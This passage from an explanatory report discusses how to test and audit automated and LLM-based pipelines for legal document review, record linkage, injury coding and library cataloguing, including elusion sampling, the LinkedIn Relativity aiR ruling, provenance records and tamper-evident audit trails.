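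O'Halloran and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The elusion test assumes that every document the reviewers accepted is relevant. When relevant documents are rare, a small sample may contain almost none of them. When they are common, finding a fair number in the sample barely lowers the estimate. The original reviewers were also checking their own work, and they knew that finding more relevant documents would mean the search was not over.

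That last reason is plausible, but the table does not support it very well. If the original reviewers had been ignoring relevant documents to get a good result, an independent reviewer should have found more of them and reported a lower recall. This happened for only two topics, and for three others the independent reviewer reported a higher recall. The more convincing explanation is that the elusion test leaves out the reviewers' mistakes, whoever carries it out.

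The blind test's results are also uncertain, because they depend on one reviewer's opinion of what was relevant and it is unclear from the paper how the researchers scaled up the samples from piles of different sizes. The researchers also had an interest in another of their findings, that Grossman and Cormack's tool had the higher recall on all six topics. But a later study found a similar gap between the two kinds of test. According to ACEDS, the law firm Redgrave reported in June 2026 that an elusion test had given one review a recall of 100 per cent, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64 per cent. The elusion sample had turned up no relevant documents among those the software discarded, and the relevant documents missing from the results were ones the reviewers had rejected.

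If people decide the doubtful cases in the injury coding or record linkage described earlier, an institution that checks only a sample of the model's decisions won't learn how accurate the people's decisions are.

### The LinkedIn ruling

In 2026, a US judge had to decide whether LinkedIn must show the results of such tests to subscribers who were suing it for allegedly monopolising its market. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its documents to 204,444, then used Relativity aiR, an LLM tool, to decide which of those were relevant. It told the subscribers that the tool needed no training examples and would make the final decisions, and that people would check samples from each category.

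The subscribers wanted the judge, Laurel Beeler, to stop LinkedIn from narrowing down the documents before an LLM made decisions about them. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work. They did not object to an LLM making the decisions.

Beeler refused to order LinkedIn to disclose the figures, and eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons. First, the case's existing rules for electronic documents required LinkedIn only to say that it was using such software, which it had done. Second, a party that wants to investigate how the other side searched must first show "a specific deficiency" in the documents it received, and the subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents that the tool would review.

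The judge treated the LLM as another version of the classifiers that courts have accepted since 2012, and gave it no special scrutiny. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that this was right, because lawyers still have to choose the documents, classify them and check the results, whichever model they use. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) emphasises that, whatever the search method, a company is usually in the best position to decide how to search its own data, and courts should not interfere without concrete evidence that something went wrong. Otherwise, many lawsuits could lead to a second dispute about the search.

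Lawyers could also misuse the figures. Grossman and Cormack complain that some parties demand a recall that no search could achieve, while others use a respectable percentage to excuse a poor search.

The main objection is that the subscribers needed evidence of a deficiency to get the figures, which were themselves the most direct evidence of one. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that measuring elusion requires data that only the company has.

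Opponents can look for other clues, such as an email that mentions a missing attachment, a gap in someone's correspondence or a document that another company handed over. These may show that a particular conversation is missing, but they are less likely to show that software missed a third of the relevant documents on every subject, because the remaining documents could look normal.

Andrew Peck, the judge who first approved such classifiers in 2012, wrote then that he might be less interested in the science behind the "black box" than in whether it found relevant documents with reasonably high recall and precision. That is a sensible way to judge opaque software, but an opponent cannot use it without the recall and precision figures. Peck, now retired as a judge, welcomes the LinkedIn ruling but still considers elusion, precision and recall important to a defensible search, even if the other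 side cannot demand them (Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, written with a colleague).

LinkedIn could probably have disclosed its elusion estimates with little effort. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* observes that the subscribers were in effect asking for the results of LinkedIn's own quality control. If people were already checking a sample of the rejected documents, they could have calculated elusion with a single division.

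The judge's first reason is stronger than her second, because the subscribers could have asked for the figures when the two sides negotiated the rules. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the case with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties agreed to share their elusion rates, error rates and prompts. But LinkedIn's rules dated from 2023 and did not mention generative AI.

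Other judges have demanded more when the parties were still arguing about how to test the software. ACEDS describes two cases, one about insulin prices and one about sexual assaults on Uber passengers, in which the courts rejected an elusion-only test and required samples from all the piles. In the insulin case, the judge expected the company to show that its test was reasonable. The LinkedIn ruling does not bind other courts, so a judge could still take the stricter approach with an LLM.

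Even a full set of figures for Relativity aiR would not have covered documents that the 25 search strings had already excluded. Beeler cited the 2013 hip-implant case to support LinkedIn's use of search terms, but according to Grossman and Cormack, the search terms in that case had captured only about 60 per cent of the relevant documents. If an LLM then found 90 per cent of those, a test of the LLM alone would show 90 per cent recall, while the recall of the whole search would be 54 per cent (0.60 × 0.90).

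Beeler had practical reasons for allowing the search terms, since the files of just two of the 19 employees involved came to about 800 gigabytes. She also told the parties to discuss whether the terms were suitable. But LinkedIn could have sampled the excluded documents without running the LLM on all of them.

A better default would be for a company whose software makes the final decisions to disclose its estimated recall, the size of each sample and whether the expert worked blind. The lawyer who signs the response must already make a reasonable inquiry, and this information would let the other side judge whether she made one.

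### Testing links between records

This method needs changes for record linkage. An institution can estimate the precision of its links by checking a random sample of them, but randomly sampling the rejected pairs is almost useless for estimating recall. If two files cover the same million people, only a million of the trillion possible pairs are true matches. A pipeline that missed 200,000 of those would have a recall of 80 per cent, but only about one in five million rejected pairs would be a missed match, so a sample of 1,600 would almost certainly contain none.

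Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) describe three better checks in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*. They tried the checks on a pipeline that joined the hospital records of mothers and babies in England. The records had no number connecting mother and baby, so the pipeline used details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy.

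The first check compares the links with a gold standard. Fifteen maternity units had recorded the health service numbers of mother and baby together, which gave the researchers 72,817 pairs that they could treat as correct. The pipeline linked 71,884 of these babies to the right mother and 636 to the wrong one, and left 297 unlinked. Its recall was 98.7 per cent, and 0.9 per cent of its links were false. But few institutions have a gold standard this good, and the units that can supply one may keep better records than the rest.

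The second check, comparing linked and unlinked records, can show which groups the pipeline tends to miss, even when nobody knows the correct links. About 12 per cent of the correctly linked babies had no recorded birthweight, compared with 78 per cent of the unlinked ones. White babies made up 68 per cent of those correctly linked and 56 per cent of those unlinked. The gold standard also showed that twins and other multiple births made up under 3 per cent of correct links but almost 20 per cent of false ones, so a study of twins would be unwise to rely on the overall error rate.

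With large files, trivial differences between groups can be statistically significant. Harron and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, and regard a result of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. The comparison works only if every record in at least one file should have a match. It would be misleading for a register of deaths, because most people without a match there are still alive.

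The third check, sensitivity analysis, repeats the research with a different linkage threshold. Harron and colleagues compared a threshold of 20 with a much stricter one of 45.

In the invented case of the two Ann Carters, the false link had a score of 0.97. If the unit had supplied the scores and the analyst had raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98, the small hospital's readmission rate could have fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. That fall would have shown her that the rate depended on a link that somebody should check before she published the rate. It would not have proved the link false, because a stricter threshold also removes true links.

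### When to test again

A good test result applies only to the version of the tool and the kind of records tested, so Grossman and Cormack recommend testing a tool on past cases before choosing it and then testing its results on the current case.

An institution should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the threshold, the categories, the instructions to the people who handle doubtful cases or, for an LLM, the prompt. The National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024), which Grossman and Cormack wrote with the information scholar Jason Baron, warns that slightly different prompts can produce wildly different answers and success rates can vary greatly between models. The article's doubts about whether LLMs can match older tools are out of date, but its reasons for testing still apply to newer models.

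A pipeline also needs a new test when its data changes, even if the pipeline stays the same. Staff could not trust an injury classifier that worked in 2019 to code Covid cases correctly in 2020. They may not notice a gradual change, so the regular sample that Measure recommended is useful for detecting such changes as well as for correcting totals. If an agency checks 400 randomly chosen machine-coded records a month, a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent will usually show up in the first month.

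A company that tests its pipeline repeatedly may be tempted to report only the best result. Suppose the true elusion is 1.3 per cent and the company wants to report 1 per cent or less. A single sample of 1,500 would produce such a figure about 18 per cent of the time. If the company drew five samples of that size and reported only the lowest figure, it would succeed almost two-thirds of the time. An institution should therefore set the sample size in advance and report every test, including those that led it to improve the pipeline.

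### Errors that a sample will probably miss

Random sampling measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose five of the 80,000 rejected documents in the first example would decide the lawsuit. A random sample of 1,500 has only about a 9 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the expert would have to read about 36,000.

Recall also gives every relevant document equal weight. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 70 per cent or more of the relevant documents in a typical search resemble each other and may matter little, while a few unusual ones are very important. Software could find all the routine documents and miss every unusual one, and its recall would still look good. They therefore recommend counting the missed documents in the sample and also reading them to see whether they have something in common.

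They also recommend searching the rejected documents for the kinds that would matter most. A lawyer might search for messages between two particular executives in the week before a company failed. Such a search cannot estimate recall, because the documents it finds are not a random sample, but it is much more likely to find a serious mistake.

The linkage unit could do the same. A random sample of 1,500 from its 600,000 links would probably include about 15 of the 6,000 doubtful pairs, all of which its clerks used to check until the manager cut that work. The sample would be large enough to estimate the overall error rate, but it would have only a one in 400 chance of including the link between the two Ann Carters, which the clerks would have checked.

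## Records that let an auditor reconstruct an output

An institution can learn from a sample that 5 per cent of its codes are wrong, but not why a particular code is wrong. To find that out, somebody has to trace the record back through the pipeline, which is possible only if the institution kept notes during processing.

Provenance is the record of a piece of data's sources, the steps applied to it, and who or what applied them. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, kept so that others can check it. If an occupation code is wrong, the provenance might show that a script altered the job title before it reached the model. The audit trail would show who deployed that script and when.

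### Tracing one wrong code

In an invented example, a statistical agency uses an LLM to code injury reports. A fire service complains that the published figures show no injuries among its paramedics this year. A coder looks up one of the service's reports and finds the entry below. She adds the last row after finding the mistake.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Employer's online form, 3 March 2026 |
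| Original text | "Firefighter/paramedic. Hurt back lifting patient into ambulance." |
| Preparation | Cleaning script, version 14. Result: "Firefighter. Hurt back lifting patient into ambulance." |
| Model | Supplier's LLM, January 2026 version |
| Instructions | Prompt 7, which includes "If the title gives two jobs, code the one the worker was doing" |
| Answer and score | Firefighter, 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.80 |
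| Reviewer | None, because the score was above the threshold |
| Change and reason | 9 June 2026, R. Silva: changed to paramedic, because the script had deleted the second job |

The coder can rule out causes one at a time. The employer named both jobs, and the prompt covered people with two jobs, but "/paramedic" disappeared during preparation. To confirm that this mattered, she puts the word back and runs the model 20 times. It chooses paramedic 19 times, and it never does without the word.

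The audit trail shows that a programmer changed the script to delete everything after a slash, to tidy up job titles for another survey, and that this change went into service on 2 February as version 14. The agency can now find every report since then with a slash in the job title and recode it. If the agency had kept only the cleaned text, the script would probably have gone on deleting people's second jobs.

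The entry is mostly version numbers, so it takes up little space. The agency needs to store each script and prompt only once, with the dates it was in use.

A link between two records needs a longer entry, with both records, the fields that agreed and the score. If an LLM compared a new record with a whole cluster, the entry should also list the cluster's contents at the time, since Han and colleagues found that the other records can change the answer. Missed matches are harder to trace because the pipeline has nothing to log for a pair that blocking kept apart, so an auditor needs the blocking rule to work out what happened.

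For the two Ann Carters, the entry would have shown that no clerk reviewed the link, and the audit trail would have shown that the manager had cut the checks.

### Following data between organisations

Scientists have long recorded where their data came from and how they processed it, so that others can repeat their work. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose using the same methods to hold organisations to account. They note that people usually lose sight of data once it passes to another organisation, and compare their idea to tracking goods through a supply chain.

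With their records, an auditor could trace a hospital's readmission rate back to the false link behind it. The linkage unit could also trace the false link forward to everyone who had received it, which it would need to do to correct the damage. A system could even use the records automatically, for instance to refuse data from a source known to be unreliable.

Decision provenance is still a concept and a research agenda. It depends on every organisation in the chain keeping compatible records and letting others see them. Suppliers may have some reason to agree, since Singh and colleagues note that the records could also clear a company by showing that it acted properly.

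### A library field for machine-made headings

Libraries can already record some of this in their catalogues. Many use MARC, a format whose numbered fields hold the title, subject headings and other details. In 2012, staff at the German National Library, the Library of Congress and OCLC, a cooperative that runs a large shared catalogue, were looking for a way to mark classifications that a machine had produced. Their work led to the proposal in the Library of Congress' *Data provenance in the MARC 21 Bibliographic Format* (2012) and then to field 883.

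The Library of Congress' *883* (2020) describes a field that indicates whether a machine produced the information fully, partially or not at all. The field can also hold the process, a confidence value, the date, the responsible agency and a link to the part of the record it describes. For example, it could show that the German National Library's program gave a book the heading for strikes on 12 March 2026, with a confidence of 0.71.

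A librarian who doubts the heading would then know whom to ask. But the field has no dedicated place for the text that the program received, the threshold, or the reason for a later change. OCLC treats every part of the field as optional, so a library can follow the standard and leave the field empty.

Since 2022, MARC has also had short provenance codes that fit inside other fields. The Library of Congress' *Appendix J* (2025) gives the example of a web link whose code names the German National Library as its author. Libraries decide whether to use these codes with AI. The software supplier Ex Libris explains in its guide, *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor*, that a library can write a rule that adds such a code to AI-generated metadata. A working group at OCLC Research still lists data provenance among its open questions about AI in cataloguing.

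### What linkers and analysts should tell each other

Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues (2017), in *GUILD*, set out what the people involved in data linkage should share:

- **Data providers** should explain whom the data cover and how they collected, checked and updated names, numbers and other identifying details.
- **Linkers** should describe their cleaning, blocking and matching, supply a score or similar indicator for each link, and compare the linked records with the unlinked ones.
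- **Analysts** should report how they allowed for linkage errors and whether a different threshold changed their results.
- **Report writers** should include as much of this as possible.

One of their examples concerns babies who die in their first day or two. These babies may not yet have a name or health service number, so linkers are less likely to match them to their mothers. The linkers work without medical details, so they cannot notice that they are missing babies who died, and the analysts may underestimate infant mortality.

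The reverse of the Ann Carter case occurs when a hospital records patients' details badly. The pipeline then misses some of the hospital's readmissions, which makes the hospital look better than it is.

The guidance is voluntary, and Gilbert and colleagues say it is neither a minimum standard nor a checklist. The experts who wrote it disagreed most about how far linkers may degrade data to protect privacy, for instance by adding random errors. The guidance also predates the use of LLMs for linkage and does not mention prompts.

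### A trail that includes people's decisions

Ojewale and colleagues make the most detailed of these proposals. They want institutions to record people's decisions about an LLM alongside its technical history. Their design has three layers. The first captures events, such as a new prompt or a change of model. The second stores them in a file that people can add to but not edit without detection. The third lets auditors search the file, compare versions and check that nobody has tampered with it.

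An auditor can detect altered entries by checking a chain of digital fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a string of characters computed from an entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes entry 50, its contents no longer match its fingerprint. If they also replace that fingerprint, entry 51 no longer matches its own.

Someone who controls the whole file can defeat a simple chain of fingerprints by changing an entry and recalculating every later fingerprint, or by deleting the last few entries. An institution can make this much harder by storing fingerprints with an outside body, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamps as one option. No chain can reveal an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

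The design has three kinds of entry for people's decisions: approvals, statements that something meets a requirement, and waivers, which allow an exception to a normal safeguard. Under this design, the linkage unit's manager would have needed a waiver to cut the checks to a tenth. The waiver would have named the manager, given the reason and set limits, such as an end date. The manager might still have cut the checks, but the waiver would have shown that this was the manager's decision and not a failure of the model.

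Suppliers could publish signed references containing a model's version number and fingerprint. An auditor could then confirm which model was in use without seeing its training data.

The table compares three of these approaches with what the coder needed to trace the fire service's error.

| Item | Field 883 | GUILD | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and preparation | No dedicated place | Yes | Yes |
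| Model or method | Name of the process | Yes | Yes, with its version |
| Instructions to an LLM | No dedicated place | No | Yes |
| Score | Yes | Yes | Can be added |
| Threshold | No dedicated place | Yes | Can be added |
| Who approved a change to the system | No | No | Yes, with the reason |
| Status | Optional part of a library standard | Voluntary guidance | Proposal with demonstration software |

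Ojewale and colleagues' small open-source program covers only part of the design. They leave for future research whether keeping such a trail changes how people behave.

### What institutions keep in practice

The German National Library already keeps part of such a history. Poley and colleagues explain that the library uses Git, a tool that stores every version of a file, for its code and settings, and a companion tool called Data Version Control for its data. A central file holds the thresholds and the maximum number of terms per publication. The library puts newly trained models into service several times a year, so to find out which model gave a book its heading, a librarian would also need the date of the heading, which field 883 can hold.

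A Brazilian government project had less orderly records. Brasil Participativo, a website where citizens propose public policies, had collected more than 42,000 proposals in about two years. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira and Rocha, 2025) describes the development of a classifier to sort them into 36 categories.

The team kept code, notes, results and logs, but no common set of identifiers connected them. The data usually arrived as a plain file with no version number or history. The team could repeat a run exactly if it used the same data file and code. To compare runs on different data files, the team had to match inputs and decisions by hand, and sometimes nobody could reconstruct an earlier output.

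In April 2025, an LLM labelled 10,186 proposals in about 95 minutes. The team used these labels for roughly six months before people checked a sample. Three experts then labelled 200 proposals without seeing the LLM's answers. At least two of them agreed on 159 proposals, and the LLM had chosen the same category for only half of those.

The team had saved the labels and the logs of how the LLM produced them, but it could not tell from these records that the labels were poor until somebody compared them with human judgement. Meanwhile, the team had been training and testing classifiers on the labels. The best classifier scored 67 per cent in a realistic test, but that score mostly measured how well it imitated the LLM.

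Many developers log little that an auditor could use. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines 85 open-source projects that had shown some interest in fairness, privacy or similar principles, and a sample of 340 logging statements.

| What the instruction logged | Share |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 73.2% |
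| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 5.0% |
| The model's weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

The 73.2 per cent figure is less damning than it looks, because a debugging message such as "text after slash removed" would have been what the coder needed, and because the projects were public software, not the pipelines of libraries or statistical agencies. But Foalem and colleagues also found that developers rarely logged the measures of fairness, privacy or explanation that their own tools could calculate. One developer, asked how their logging supported responsible AI, said that it didn't, because there was no commitment from the top.

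### Auditing the whole chain

An auditor can have a complete record of the model and still miss an error in the script that runs before it. The Brazilian project shows how much a pipeline's accuracy can differ from that of its models. The team tried using one classifier for common categories and another for rare ones. Tested separately, they were right 77 and 75 per cent of the time. When the team ran them together, accuracy fell to 53 per cent, because the first classifier was overconfident and kept proposals that should have gone to the second. A single classifier was right 66 per cent of the time.

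In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for AI audits that cover how the parts of a system work together. They screened 4,259 search results, many of them duplicates or unrelated papers, and found 58 relevant documents. Almost two thirds of the 58 proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

Even these documents rarely traced a system from the original supplier to the final user. Only about a quarter discussed involving outside suppliers. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, its dependence on partners for models and training data limited what the auditors could examine. The search ended in November 2024, so the review may miss recent progress.

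Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where independent auditors follow set standards and test the assembled system as well as its parts. Auditors of medical devices can also get full access to what they examine, even though the manufacturers have trade secrets too. This weakens the argument that secrecy makes whole-chain audits of AI impossible. However, regulators support auditors in aviation and medical devices, while a library that wants to audit its supplier can usually rely only on its contract.

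### What even a good record cannot recover

An LLM may give a different answer when rerun. Ferreira and Rocha saw this even when they kept all the settings the same. An institution should therefore save the original answer rather than rely on recreating it. Repeated runs can still show how stable the answer is. If the LLM returns firefighter in 11 of 20 runs and paramedic in the other 9, the original code was close to a coin toss, whatever its confidence score.

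The model may also no longer be available by the time somebody complains. Suppliers retire old versions, and they can cut off a customer. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could object only through an online form. A customer that loses access can't rerun an old decision. An institution can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, as the Brazilian team did, and keeping a copy of each version. Otherwise, it can ask the supplier to include continued access to old versions in the contract, and rely on saved inputs and outputs if the supplier refuses.

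Logs also hold personal data. The fire service's entry describes a worker's injury, and a linkage log could reunite names and medical details that the institution deliberately separated. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging fingerprints and shortened summaries, with the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open. A fingerprint alone poorly protects a simple value such as a birth date, because a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 40,000 possible birth dates of living people. Including a secret random number in the fingerprint calculation prevents this.

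A log that nobody may edit can conflict with a person's legal right to have data erased. If the institution keeps personal details outside the log, it can delete them without altering the log. Staff also need protection, because the institution could use a log of every reviewer's decisions to monitor how fast they work, which Ojewale and colleagues warn against.

Storage is a smaller problem for most data work. At two kilobytes each, entries for all 600,000 of the linkage unit's links would take up 1.2 gigabytes. But someone has to keep the entries long enough, and the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for some logs would often be too short for statistics that appear a year or more after the events they describe.

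A log records the order of events but not their causes. An auditor can see from it that a model gave the two Ann Carters a score of 0.97, but not why. Asking an LLM to explain its old answer doesn't reliably reveal the reason, since the explanation may not reflect how the LLM produced the answer. The coder found the cause of the fire service's error by changing the text and running the model again, which the log made possible.

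### Named owners and a way to correct records

Someone also has to read the log and be able to act on it. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording who owns the system in use and who has the authority to return it to an earlier version. The Brazilian project had no catalogue of who was accountable for which data and rules, so staff had to rely on what their colleagues remembered.

The linkage unit could name one person for the threshold, another for the clerks' checks and a third for dealing with the supplier. Each would need a regular date for reviewing a sample of entries and the power to stop the pipeline. Without that power, they would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could not prevent. The system can also log who opened the records and when, which would show if nobody had looked at them for six months.

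Affected people need a way to use the records as well. Singh and colleagues argue that provenance can support their legal rights by showing where an organisation got their data and who received it. For a disputed link, a workable procedure would have five steps:

1. The person learns which records the institution joined and which details matched.
2. A named owner checks her evidence and replies by a fixed date.
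3. The institution separates the records and logs the reason.
4. It tells everyone who received the false link, and they correct any results that relied on it.
5. It marks the two records as belonging to different people, so that the next run does not join them again.

Correcting a record does not correct the pipeline that produced it, and institutions could easily forget to correct the pipeline too. When experts at the German National Library assess a sample of records, they add missing subject terms, and the library uses the corrected records to train later models.

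This procedure would have helped the single parent in East Yorkshire, who knew that HMRC had stopped her child benefit, but not the two Ann Carters, who had no reason to suspect that the unit had joined their records. The analyst would have to raise the query for them. She has no names, but she could send the linkage unit the code for the suspicious patient record, and a clerk there could look up the two addresses.
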